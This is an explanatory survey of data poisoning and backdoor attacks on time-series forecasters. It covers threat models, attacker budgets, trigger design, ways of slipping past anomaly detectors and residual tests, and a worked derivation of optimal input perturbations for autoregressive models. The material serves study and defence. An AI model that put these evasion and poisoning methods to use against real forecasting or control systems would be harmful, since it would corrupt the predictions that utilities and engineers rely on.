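# Data poisoning of sequential and time-series models

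## Data poisoning when the data are ordered in time

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker alters some of the training records, or adds others, so that the model makes errors that serve the attacker. Much of the research concerns models that classify separate items, such as images or emails. But many models in everyday use learn from measurements ordered in time, such as hourly electricity demand, traffic counts, commodity prices, and sensor readings from an industrial plant. Each value in such data usually depends on earlier ones, and forecasting models use that dependence to make predictions.

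### Series, forecasts and training windows

A time series is a list of measurements in the order in which someone took them. Where several instruments record side by side, as road sensors do, the result is a multivariate series, and each instrument supplies one channel. One of the simplest forecasters is the autoregressive model of order *d*, or AR(*d*), which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last *d* values:

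$$\hat{x}_t = \alpha + \theta_1 x_{t-1} + \theta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \theta_d x_{t-d}$$

Here α is a constant and the θs are weights. The forecaster estimates both from past data, commonly by least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of squared errors.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) gives a small example. A forecaster knows Monday's value, 1, and Tuesday's, 2, and wants to forecast the next three days. The model has order two, with a weight of 0.5 on the most recent day, −0.6 on the day before, and no constant. Wednesday's forecast is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The forecaster has no measurement for Wednesday, so Thursday's forecast uses the 0.4 instead, giving 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1. Friday's forecast, −0.74, uses only the two forecasts before it.

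In recursive forecasting, each forecast becomes an input to the next. A direct forecaster fits a separate model for each future step, and each model uses only measured values. A single model can also output all the steps together, as all nine neural architectures did in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026). The number of future steps is called the horizon. The method affects how a false value spreads. A false value for Tuesday would reach the recursive forecast for Friday through the forecasts for both Wednesday and Thursday, while a direct model for Friday would take it in once, as an input.

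Training requires many examples, and often there is only one long history to draw on. The usual solution is to cut the history into overlapping training windows, each of which pairs a stretch of past values with what came next. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, illustrate this with a series of six values, *a* to *f*, and a model of order two. In time order, their table looks like this:

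| Training example | Inputs | Value to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *b*, *c* | *d* |
| 3 | *c*, *d* | *e* |
| 4 | *d*, *e* | *f* |

The value *c* appears three times, once as the answer and twice as an input, so falsifying it corrupts three of the four examples. Neural forecasters generally use longer windows. With twelve steps of history and a horizon of twelve, one altered value enters 24 examples, by the formula in Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), *The Target Betrays the Trigger*.

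### The static case: an image classifier

For comparison, a program that tells handwritten 7s from handwritten 1s is trained on a table. Each row holds the pixels of one image, with its label, "7" or "1", in a separate column. The standard assumption is that the rows are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): every image comes from the same source, and none carries information about any other, so the order of the rows doesn't matter.

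Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), poisoned a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The attack starts with a copy of a training image whose label the attacker has flipped. It keeps that label fixed and adjusts the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the retrained classifier's error on a separate set of images. The attack adds only this one image and leaves the rest of the training data unchanged.

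In an inference-time attack, the attacker alters the image given to a trained classifier rather than the training set, perhaps by changing a few pixels in a 7 until the output is "1". The classifier's parameters do not change, so the attack does not affect its output on later unaltered images.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that stays dormant until the attacker activates it. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which the attacker inserts a small pattern, the trigger, into a few training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but assigns the chosen class to images that contain the trigger. Testing the model on clean images is therefore unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

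### What order changes

In a forecasting window, the labels are the next values of the same series, and a few steps later those values serve as inputs. An attacker who can write to the series can therefore change the labels too, without breaking into a second database. But changing a target also changes the inputs of later windows, which limits the attacker's choices. Alfeld and colleagues concluded in 2019 that existing attacks on regression could not be used for this reason, since they changed either the inputs or the targets but never both.

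Backdoor attacks on forecasters use the same arrangement. Lin and colleagues insert a trigger into the series and place a false continuation, the target pattern, directly after it. In every window that spans both, the target pattern then appears to follow naturally from the trigger.

The point about labels applies to forecasting in particular, not to all work with time series. A heartbeat classifier, for example, receives a complete recording with a separate label, much as an image classifier receives a labelled picture. According to *TimeGuard* (2026), a study of defences for forecasters, earlier research on time-series backdoors mostly concerned this sort of classification, using physiological or activity signals.

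Neighbouring windows also share values, which makes it harder to separate clean examples from poisoned ones. A row in the image table either contains the attacker's changes or does not, but a training window may contain only the last third of a trigger or the first half of a target pattern. Lin and colleagues therefore had to introduce a graded measure. A window counts towards the attack only if its history includes the whole trigger, and its weight depends on how much of the target pattern falls within the horizon. Overlap also complicates cleaning, because deleting one suspicious window leaves the same false values in the windows next to it.

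Overlap comes from how people prepare the data, but successive readings also depend on each other because of the process being measured. A reservoir that is full at noon will not be empty a minute later. This dependence can work against the attacker, because a false reading that is plausible on its own may still fit badly with the readings before and after it. Images in a shuffled dataset can't be checked against their neighbors in this way.

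Order in time limits what an attacker can know. Someone falsifying a live sensor has to choose today's value before seeing tomorrow's, while an attacker poisoning a collection of images can inspect all of it first. Lin and colleagues apply this restriction to their triggers, whose shape at time *t* may depend only on data up to *t* − 1, but not to the whole attack. Their attacker chooses which times to poison by finding moments at which a clean model forecast badly, and measuring those errors requires the values that followed.

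Alfeld and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who sees every input value before altering any of them, as a company might when it misreports its past accounts. They leave the attacker who must act day by day to future work, noting that such an attacker can do no better than one who sees all the data. How much the order of events restricts an attacker therefore depends on access, and it restricts someone tampering with a stream far more than someone editing an archive.

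### From network traffic to forecasting

Theoretical work on malicious training data goes back at least to 1993, when Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on how much of it a learner can tolerate. For the learner to keep its error rate below ε, the attacker's share of the training points must in general stay below ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly under 5% when ε is 5%. Their result concerned separate examples with no order in time.

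Early studies of poisoning as a security problem dealt largely with streams of network traffic. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) distinguished "causative" attacks, which influence training, from "exploratory" ones, which do not. Their running example was an intrusion detector, which learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at departures from it. They analysed a simple version that draws a sphere around the average of past traffic, treats everything outside as abnormal, and regularly retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker can send traffic that lies at the edge of the sphere, which shifts the average and moves the sphere with it, and repeat this until the sphere covers the intrusion. The timing matters because sending all the bad traffic in the first round moves the sphere only a limited distance, while spreading it over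 many rounds removes that limit.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tried a related idea on traffic measurements from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few main patterns in how traffic varies together across links. It learned these patterns from one week's data and applied them to the next week's. An attacker who added junk traffic during the training week could hide a later denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a target with traffic. The detector missed 4% of these attacks when trained on clean data, and 24% when the attacker had increased traffic along the poisoned route by an average of 10%. In a slower variant, called "Boiling Frog", the traffic grew by 5% from week to week, and after three weeks the attacker had an even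 chance of evading detection. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) added a defence in their follow-up paper, *Antidote*.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) examined detectors that update continuously. Their attacker could send new data to a web server but could not change the data already stored there.

Poisoning research dealt with data that arrive over time almost from the start, but order mattered in these systems mainly because the detectors retrained. The PCA detector treated each week's 2,016 five-minute measurements as rows of a table, so shuffling them within the week would not have changed the patterns it learned. It also had no target to predict, as a forecaster does. When Biggio and colleagues studied support vector machines in 2012, they observed that earlier studies had covered only simple anomaly detectors, and the handwritten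 digits they used themselves had no order in time.

Attacks on forecasting models came later. Alfeld and colleagues studied attacks on autoregressive models in 2016, describing the work as a move to a "non-iid setting", and the 2019 paper extended the attack to the training stage. Attacks on neural forecasters followed. *BadTime* (2025), which concerns long-horizon forecasts, notes that earlier attacks on forecasting models operated at test time. *TimeGuard* credits *BACKTIME* with the first backdoor in a forecaster. By November 2026, Obioma and colleagues had tested a defence against four published attacks of this kind.

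### Two meanings of "poisoning"

The attacker in the 2016 paper knows the forecaster's model and changes the recent values fed into it, such as Monday's and Tuesday's in the example above. The model's weights stay fixed, so this is not data poisoning in the sense used for image classifiers, although the paper's title uses the term. In its review of related work, the paper separates poisoning a learner's training data from attacking an already-learned model, and likens its attacker's motivation to that of a spammer disguising a message to get past a finished filter. Three years later, Alfeld and colleagues described the 2016 method as a "deployment-time" attack and contrasted it with their new training-time attack.

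An attack is data poisoning if it changes the model's parameters, and an inference-time attack if the parameters stay fixed. Some papers call both data poisoning, which is understandable because both can begin with the same falsified ledger or sensor log. The same false reading can even have both effects, first distorting today's forecast as an input and later distorting the model when someone retrains on the log. But these effects differ in how long they last and how a defender might undo them.

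### A separate subject, or the same one with more constraints?

The clearest argument for treating ordered data separately comes from control engineering. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, considers a system whose state at each step depends on the previous state, a control input and random noise:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

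The engineer does not know *A* and *B* and estimates them from one continuous record, or trajectory. Russo argues that the machine-learning literature on poisoning relies on assumptions, such as independence between samples, that generally fail for these systems, and that the systems therefore need different methods of attack and detection.

The equation shows why detection might differ. Suppose the state is a single number, *A* is 0.7, and an attacker raises one recorded state by 1. Compared with the true system, the record now has an unexplained jump of +1 into that moment and another of −0.7 out of it. These two errors are linked, whereas altering one image in an i.i.d. dataset leaves no such trace in the next example. Because of this link, keeping the alteration small is not enough to hide it, and Russo designs an attack that also takes account of statistical tests for patterns in the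 leftover errors.

The opposing view starts from the mathematics that the two fields share. In the notation of the 2019 paper by Alfeld and colleagues, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta \in C} \; \ell_A\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \ell_B(v + \delta;\, \theta)$$

The clean data are *v*, the attacker's changes are δ, and *C* is the set of changes the attacker can make. The attack is a bi-level optimisation. In the inner problem, on the right, a learner fits parameters θ to the corrupted data by minimising a loss ℓ<sub>B</sub>. In the outer problem, the attacker anticipates this and picks the changes that bring the fitted model closest to the attacker's goal, as measured by ℓ<sub>A</sub>.

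The two-level formulation of poisoning does not refer to time. The attack on the digit classifier has the same form, with an added image in place of δ. In the autoregressive case, cutting the series into windows adds one factor to the calculation of the attacker's best next step, and the rest is ordinary regression. Lin and colleagues present their formula as a refinement of the standard backdoor problem, and even Russo states the attacker's goal as a two-level problem, with a controller in place of a classifier. The tests that Russo's attack must evade are also long-established tools of time-series statistics, which a defender could borrow.

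The paper by Alfeld and colleagues supports both sides. It fits the time-series attack into a general framework, but it also reports that no earlier attack on regression would work on windowed data without modification. Even with a common formula, proof and experiment are needed to establish how much damage a given number of false values can do, and whether a defence that protects an image classifier will protect a forecaster.

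## Who can change which values, and when

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, what they know, and what they want. Published attacks on time-series models differ on all three, even some that share a name, so their results are hard to compare without knowing these assumptions.

### The life of one false reading

Suppose a utility forecasts a factory's electricity demand every hour, using the last twelve hourly readings to predict the next twelve. Between noon and 1 p.m. on Tuesday, the factory uses 60 kilowatt-hours, but its meter reports 90.

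The reading is first an input to the forecast issued at 13:00 and the eleven after it. By 01:00 on Wednesday it has dropped out of the twelve-hour history, and the model has not changed. If the utility corrects the noon value at 15:00, the 15:00 forecast is the same as it would have been without the error.

If nobody corrects the log and the utility retrains at the end of the month, the reading also appears in 24 training examples. In the earliest, the forecast period starts at 01:00 on Tuesday, and the noon reading is the last of twelve values to predict. Each later example starts an hour later, so the reading moves towards the front of the targets. It then becomes the most recent input in the example that starts at 13:00, and finally the oldest. As a target, the 90 can raise predictions for mornings like Tuesday's, while as an input followed by an ordinary afternoon, it can teach the model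 to give high readings less weight.

The utility can tell the two kinds of attack apart by putting the correct number back into the live feed. If the forecasts recover, the attack was on inference. If they don't, the model has learned from the false value, and the utility must retrain it on corrected data.

The live reading distorts twelve forecasts at full strength, while the logged reading can affect every forecast the retrained model makes, but only weakly. This is because only 24 of the 8,737 training examples from a year of hourly data, about 0.3%, contain the logged reading. A poisoner therefore usually needs many false values, or a few very influential ones.

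An attacker must falsify a live reading before the forecast it is meant to distort, but can alter a log at any time before the next retraining. Someone checking the live feed can compare a suspect reading only with earlier ones. An auditor of the log can also compare it with later readings, and has more time to do so. However, a distorted live forecast becomes apparent within hours, when actual demand is known, whereas the errors of a slightly worse model may look ordinary.

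A false reading can distort both live forecasts and later training, depending on where it is stored. If the utility trains on a separately verified billing record, the reading affects only the live forecasts. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, assume an attacker who can alter live inputs but not the training data. That separation holds for a model trained once, but not if the operator later retrains it on the altered feed. In the online detectors that Kloft and Laskov studied, there may be no separation at all, because the detector may update after every data point without anyone verifying that point.

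### Write access

The weakest form of access lets an attacker add new data but not change existing data. Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker with only this access, which they call "append" permission, as opposed to "write" permission. Append permission is a realistic assumption for packets, emails and transactions, which anyone can generate. An hourly meter records only one value per hour, so an attacker needs write permission to replace the true value.

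An attacker with access to a sensor, or to the link that carries its readings, can falsify values as they arrive. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker with this power over training data, who can alter each item before the learner sees it.

The attacker can also change the quantity being measured instead of tampering with the instruments. In one example from Alfeld and colleagues, a paper mill influences a forecast of electricity use by turning on heaters to raise its consumption or cutting production to lower it. In their later paper, a company shifts sales from one quarter to the next before a buyer examines its profits, which can be legal. Chen and Zhu (2019) analyze this kind of attack mathematically in *State Attack on Autoregressive Models*, where an attacker alters the state of the environment while a forecaster observes it. Every record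 in such an attack is accurate, so comparing the log with the meter won't detect it. But the mill has to pay for any extra electricity it uses, and the change may also affect later values.

An attacker who can rewrite stored history has much more power, and most backdoor attacks on forecasters assume this ability. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026), the attacker likewise rewrites the record of an experiment on a physical system, but changes only the measured states, because the engineer chose the control inputs and might notice a change to them.

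*BadTime* gives the attacker the most access. The victim uploads data, model design and training settings to an outside platform that the attacker runs. The attacker can then change the data and the training procedure, but not the design, which the victim can inspect. After the victim deploys the model, the attacker also needs to write a trigger into a few live inputs, for instance by tampering with smart meters or spoofing their readings in transit.

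A backdoor requires access to both the training data and the live inputs, because an attacker who can edit only the training data cannot choose when the backdoor activates.

### Knowledge of the model and the data

Researchers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows the model's internals and "black-box" when the attacker does not. The labels can mislead because they often refer only to the model. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), which describes a backdoor attack on forecasters, calls its setting black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, even though the attacker has full access to the training data.

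At the other extreme, the attacker in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) knows the whole data stream and its order, the training algorithm and its settings, and any defence in use. Kloft and Laskov defend assumptions of this kind with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They add that an eavesdropper can collect roughly the data the detector trains on and use it to rebuild the model. Assuming such a knowledgeable attacker is sound practice for testing a defence, but it is less useful for judging how often real attackers could carry out the attack.

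Simple forecasters can also give themselves away. In the example with Monday's and Tuesday's values from the previous section, the published forecasts for Wednesday to Friday were 0.4, −1 and −0.74. Alfeld and colleagues point out that an observer who knows Tuesday's value, 2, and the model's order needs nothing else. The forecasts for Thursday and Friday give two equations:

$$-1 = 0.4\,\theta_1 + 2\,\theta_2, \qquad -0.74 = -\theta_1 + 0.4\,\theta_2$$

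Their only solution is θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6, the forecaster's exact weights. This method does not work on a neural network with many thousands of weights, so attackers typically train a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that an attack designed on it also works on the real one.

The attack by Digge and colleagues requires less knowledge of the model than most. The attacker has the recorded data but no model of the physical system, and does not know how the engineer will design the controller. The attack assumes only that the engineer will choose a controller that would stabilise the system described by the falsified data.

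### Knowledge of the future

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, give a formula for the causal constraint, the rule that a live attacker can use only past readings:

$$r_t = g(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-d-1})$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the change made to the value at time *t*, *g* is the attacker's rule, and *d* is the delay in computing and delivering the change. With hourly readings and a delay of one hour, a change to the 15:00 reading can depend only on readings up to 13:00.

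The longer an attacker waits, the more values they have seen but the fewer they can still change. Gong and colleagues eased this trade-off in an attack on a speech-command classifier. They used a conventional attack to find effective changes to complete old recordings, then trained a network to predict those changes from only the part of a recording received so far.

Some attackers can also make only a limited number of changes. In *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the attacker decides at each step whether to alter the current item and cannot go back to an earlier one. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues likewise attack fewer than 10% of time steps. Their rule selects steps with unusually wide prediction intervals, which normally indicate low confidence, although they describe these steps as moments when the forecaster is confident.

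The constraint is especially awkward for a live trigger. Lin and colleagues use triggers four steps long and compute all four values from readings that precede the first. On the factory's meter, an attacker would have to compute a trigger running from 13:00 to 16:00 from data up to noon. The trigger replaces the true readings with small variations around the noon value, so if demand jumped at 14:00, the altered readings would not show it and might disagree with those from nearby meters. Lin and colleagues therefore require the trigger to stay close to the recent past.

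Zhang and colleagues call an attacker "clairvoyant" if it acts step by step but knows all the data still to come. No one tampering with a live sensor has that knowledge, but the assumption gives an upper bound on what such a person could achieve. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compare attackers with and without knowledge of future data. Their "semi-online" attacker knows the whole stream and can insert examples anywhere in it, while their "fully-online" attacker knows only the past and can insert examples only at positions set in advance.

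An attacker who edits an archived series can see the values that follow each point, so they don't have to predict them. They can also test a change by training a surrogate model on the edited data, then revise the change and test again. Backdoor attacks are still partly constrained, because the trigger planted in the archive must be one the attacker can later produce in live data, before seeing the values that follow.

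How much the constraint hampers a live attacker depends on how predictable the series is. Zhang and colleagues assume that each item is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so an attacker can learn the distribution from earlier items but can't use them to predict the next one more closely. In a real time series, the last reading often helps predict the next. Gong and colleagues rely on this dependence, which leaves a live attacker less handicapped on a smooth, regular series than the formula alone would imply.

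### What the attacker wants

The simplest goal is a wrong forecast in any direction, which is what the attacker in Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues' work wants. Producing a specific forecast is harder. The paper mill wants demand forecasts to follow a particular path, and may care more about some days than others. In training-time attacks, the target can be the model itself. In Alfeld and colleagues' 2019 paper, a company selling itself wants the buyer to fit weights that forecast rising profits.

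A backdoor must stay dormant until the trigger appears and, as *TimeGuard* specifies, leave forecasts unchanged on channels the attacker did not choose. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, the attacker also controls where in the forecast the pattern appears.

Attackers have other goals when the system does not forecast. Kloft and Laskov's attacker wants a detector to accept one particular intrusion. Digge and colleagues' attacker wants the engineer to install a controller that makes the real system unstable. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) consider classifiers that adapt to concept drift, which is a change in the character of the data. False data can imitate drift and make the classifier adapt to a change that never happened, or can slow its response to a real one.

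Studies of online learners also differ in when they measure the damage. Wang and colleagues' semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, not errors along the way. Their fully-online attacker tries to raise the total error on clean examples over the whole stream, so it benefits from doing harm early.

### Budgets

Any attacker with unlimited changes can do great damage, so studies impose a budget. Alfeld and colleagues (2016) tie theirs to concrete situations. A hacker who inflates a website's visitor count with a network of infected computers can add at most β false visits a day and cannot remove real ones:

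$$0 \le \delta_i \le \beta \quad \text{for each day } i$$

This limit applies to each step and allows only increases. A trader who uses a store of β units of natural gas to inflate past figures has a limit on the total change instead, δ₁ + δ₂ + … ≤ β, and also can't make negative changes. An attacker limited to 10 per step can alter five readings by 10 each, while one limited to 10 in total can put the whole amount into the most influential reading or spread it out. The paper mill has no fixed limit, but its cost grows with the square of each change, so one large change costs more than several small ones with the same total.

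*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) assumes the attacker can alter each input only once, on arrival, even though the input then appears in several windows. It limits the average size of the changes, so leaving some inputs unaltered allows a larger change later. Kloft and Laskov instead cap the attacker's share of the traffic and, separately, the false alarms the attack causes.

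Backdoor studies usually report the amount of poisoning as a percentage, which is where comparisons with image classifiers most easily go wrong. Lin and colleagues poison 3% of timestamps in 30% of channels, but each chosen timestamp marks a whole event, with a four-step trigger and a seven-step target pattern. In a series of 10,000 steps and 100 channels, 300 such events can alter 300 × 11 × 30 = 99,000 of the million values, or 9.9%. Multiplying the two reported percentages gives only 0.9%, which makes the attack sound smaller than poisoning 3% of a set of images.

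The number of affected training examples also changes. When each window has 12 steps of history and 12 of forecast, only one window per event has the full trigger in its history and the full pattern in its forecast period. Six more contain the full trigger and part of the pattern. By Obioma and colleagues' formula, an altered stretch of 11 steps overlaps 34 windows in total.

| | 3% of 10,000 images | 3% of 10,000 timestamps in 30 of 100 channels |
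|---|---|---|
| Poisoning events | 300 | 300 |
| Share of all values altered | At most 3% | Up to 9.9% |
| Examples with the complete attack | 300 | About 300 |
| Examples with the full trigger and part of the pattern | 0 | Up to 1,800 |
| Examples with any altered value | 300 | Up to all of them |

The upper figures assume that events are spread evenly through the series. Events can also cluster and overlap, which lowers the counts. Even so, discarding every window the attacker touched may leave a defender with little data, whereas discarding every image the attacker touched leaves 97% of it.

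Poisoning percentages from different forecasting papers aren't directly comparable either. *BadTime* measures its poisoning rate in windows rather than timestamps, with a default of 10%. Because its attacker runs the training, it can alter the chosen windows without changing overlapping ones, which an attacker who edits the series itself cannot do.

### How researchers judge stealth

People can often spot a tampered image, but Lin and colleagues argue that human judgement is unreliable for time series, which take specialist knowledge to read. They instead trained two anomaly detectors on clean data and measured how well these found the poisoned stretches. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned point as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the scores across five datasets ran from 0.50 to 0.65.

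Those scores show only that these two detectors did not rate the stretches as unusual. Obioma and colleagues compared the planted stretches with each other and found a median correlation of 1.000 between target patterns within a channel. Clean stretches from the same time on other days were nearly uncorrelated in the traffic and weather data, but much more correlated in the electricity data, where demand repeats daily. An attack that passes a test of one stretch at a time can therefore still be caught by a test for repetition.

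Studies often use a size limit on each change as a proxy for stealth, but small changes can still be conspicuous if they break the series' usual pattern. *BadTime* therefore also penalises abrupt steps and values outside the historical range. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measure how well a separate detector recognises the altered inputs, and assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the detector.

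Control engineers have stricter checks because they often know the form of the system's equation. In one of these, the residual test, they look for patterns in the model's leftover errors. Russo designed an attack to pass this test.

Digge and colleagues also ask whether the false data could form a single sequence of states. An engineer may store a run as pairs of states, such as 5 to 6 and then 6 to 7. If an attacker changes the first pair to "5 to 8" and leaves the second alone, the state after the first step is both 8 and 6, which no single run could produce. A "trajectory-compatible" attack changes the state in both places. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, since any rewritten sequence of states satisfies it, however physically implausible, and an engineer who knows roughly how the plant behaves could still reject the data.

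### The studies side by side

The strongest assumptions in this literature are that the attacker has full access to the clean series or controls training. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues consider full access often unrealistic because companies usually keep historical data in secure systems. It is more plausible when the series is public or the attacker supplies it. Control of training requires the victim to outsource training to a dishonest contractor. Live attacks avoid both assumptions but generally require detailed knowledge of the model, and backdoors require access at two separate times.

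| Study | What the attacker can write | Knowledge of model and data | Sees later values before acting? | Goal | Demanding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov | New traffic only | Algorithm, current model, training data | Not required | Missed alarm | Exact knowledge of the model throughout |
| Alfeld and colleagues (2016) | Inputs to a fixed model | Full model | Yes, all inputs | Chosen forecast | Seeing every input before changing any |
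| Gong and colleagues | The part of a live input still to come | Depends on the attack imitated | No | Wrong label | Many similar recordings to learn from |
| Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | Live inputs at selected steps | Full model, recent data | No | Large forecast error | Full access to the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each training item as it arrives | Usually the update rule, plus past data | No | Chosen or damaged model | Intercepting the whole stream |
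| Wang and colleagues | Extra training examples | Model and defence | Semi-online yes, fully-online no | Chosen final model, or high error throughout | Knowing the whole stream (semi-online) |
| Alfeld and colleagues (2019) | The stored series | Series, windowing and learner | Yes | Chosen model | Full knowledge of data and learner |
| Lin and colleagues | Stretches of the stored series, then live triggers | Clean series, surrogate model | In the archive only | Backdoor | Full clean series and later live access |
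| *Beyond Immediate Activation* | Stored series, then live triggers | All training data, not the architecture | In the archive only | Backdoor at a chosen position | Full training data and later live access |
| *BadTime* | Training data and procedure, then a few live inputs | Data, architecture and settings | In the archive only | Backdoor | Control of the victim's training |
| Digge and colleagues | Recorded states, not control inputs | Recorded data only | Yes | Unstable controller | Rewriting nearly the whole state record |

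## Calculating the effect of altered inputs on a fixed forecasting model

Anyone who knows the weights of a linear forecaster can calculate exactly how a false reading will change its forecasts. This applies to inference-time attacks, which leave the weights fixed.

### One false reading in the simplest model

An AR(1) model puts a single weight, φ, on the last value:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \alpha + \varphi x_t$$

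If someone raises the last reading by 1, the first forecast rises by φ. A recursive forecaster uses that forecast as the input for the next one, so the second forecast rises by φ<sup>2</sup>, and the forecast *k* steps ahead rises by φ<sup>k</sup>. The constant α cancels because it is the same with or without the false reading.

| Weight φ | Change after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
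| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.61 | 2.59 |

A process is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its mean and variance, stay the same over time. An AR(1) process is stationary when φ lies between −1 and 1, and the effect of a false reading fades over the same range. At φ = 1 the process is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus noise. If the model has no constant, its forecast for every future day is today's value, so an error of 1 in today's reading makes each of those forecasts wrong by 1.

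In models with more weights, stationarity guarantees only that the effect eventually fades, and the first forecast can change by more than the reading did. For example, a model with weights of 1.2 and −0.5 is stationary, but raising the last reading by 1 changes the next four forecasts by 1.2, 0.94, 0.53 and 0.16.

Within a single forecast, φ<sup>k</sup> is the factor by which the error is multiplied k steps ahead. It doesn't measure how long the error affects later forecasts. An AR(1) model uses only the latest reading, so the false value no longer affects new forecasts once tomorrow's true reading arrives, even if φ is 1.

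### Two days of history

In the example from Alfeld and colleagues, Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, and the model gives a weight of 0.5 to the latest day and −0.6 to the day before. If the attacker raises Tuesday's value from 2 to 3, Wednesday's forecast rises by 0.5. Thursday's forecast falls by 0.35, because Wednesday's higher forecast adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and Tuesday's higher value subtracts 0.6. Friday's forecast changes by 0.5 × (−0.35) − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.475.

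| Day | Original forecast | Change if Tuesday rises by 1 | Change if Monday rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Thursday | −1 | −0.35 | −0.3 |
| Friday | −0.74 | −0.475 | +0.21 |

Although this model is stationary, a false value for Tuesday changes Friday's forecast more than Thursday's. The effect shrinks by about 23% per step on average, but it oscillates between positive and negative.

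Because the model is linear, changes in the forecasts are proportional to changes in the readings, and the effects of changing several readings add together. Raising Tuesday's reading by 2 instead of 1 doubles every number in its column. Raising both days by 1 moves Wednesday's forecast by only −0.1 because the two effects nearly cancel, whereas raising Monday by 1 and lowering Tuesday by 1 moves it by −1.1. These changes do not depend on the true readings, so an attacker can calculate the table before seeing any data.

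### The general attack

For longer models, Alfeld and colleagues do the same bookkeeping with a matrix, *S*, that moves the series forward one step. In the example it is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -0.6 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top two rows shift the existing values along, and the bottom row computes the new forecast. The history is (0, 1, 2), with a zero filling the unused first place. One multiplication by *S* gives (1, 2, 0.4), a second gives (2, 0.4, −1), and a third gives the three forecasts, (0.4, −1, −0.74). For a horizon of *h* steps, the forecast after an attack is

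$$\hat{t}_\delta = S^h (x + Z\delta) = f + M\delta$$

Here *x* is the true history, δ lists the attacker's changes, and *Z* maps them to their positions in that history. The original forecast is *f* = *S*<sup>h</sup>*x*. The matrix *M* = *S*<sup>h</sup>*Z* gives the effect of each altered input on each forecast, so in the example its columns are the two columns of changes in the table above.

The attacker has a target forecast, *t*, and solves

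$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert f + M\delta - t \rVert_{\ell} + \lVert \delta \rVert_{e} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_{c} \le \beta$$

The first term is the attacker's loss, which measures how far the forecast is from the target. The second is the effort required to make the changes. The constraint is the budget β. Alfeld and colleagues mostly use a weighted squared error for the loss, with a matrix *W* that sets the weights according to how much the attacker cares about each future day. The problem is then a quadratic program, which standard software solves even with budget limits.

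If the attacker has no fixed budget but pays a cost that grows with the square of each change, like the paper mill in the previous section, there is an explicit solution. With half the weighted squared error as the loss and λδ<sup>T</sup>*H*δ as the cost, the best attack is

$$\delta^* = (M^T W M + 2\lambda H)^{-1} M^T W (t - f)$$

The gap between the target and the original forecast is *t* − *f*. Multiplying by *M*<sup>T</sup>*W* converts that gap into a direction for changing the inputs. The inverse sets the size of each change, accounting for overlap between the days' effects and shrinking the changes as the penalty weight λ rises.

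Suppose the attacker cares only about Friday and wants a forecast of 0 instead of −0.74. When λ is close to zero and changes to both days are penalized equally, the formula raises Monday by about 0.58 and lowers Tuesday by about 1.30. Changing only one day would require lowering Tuesday by 1.56 or raising Monday by 3.52. The two-day change also lowers Wednesday's forecast from 0.4 to about −0.6.

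### Forecasts that no attack can produce

Even an attacker with no budget limit cannot produce every sequence of forecasts. Alfeld and colleagues give the example of a target of (1, 10, 10) for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Friday's forecast depends only on the two forecasts before it, so if those are 1 and 10, the model must forecast 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4 for Friday, whatever false history the attacker supplies.

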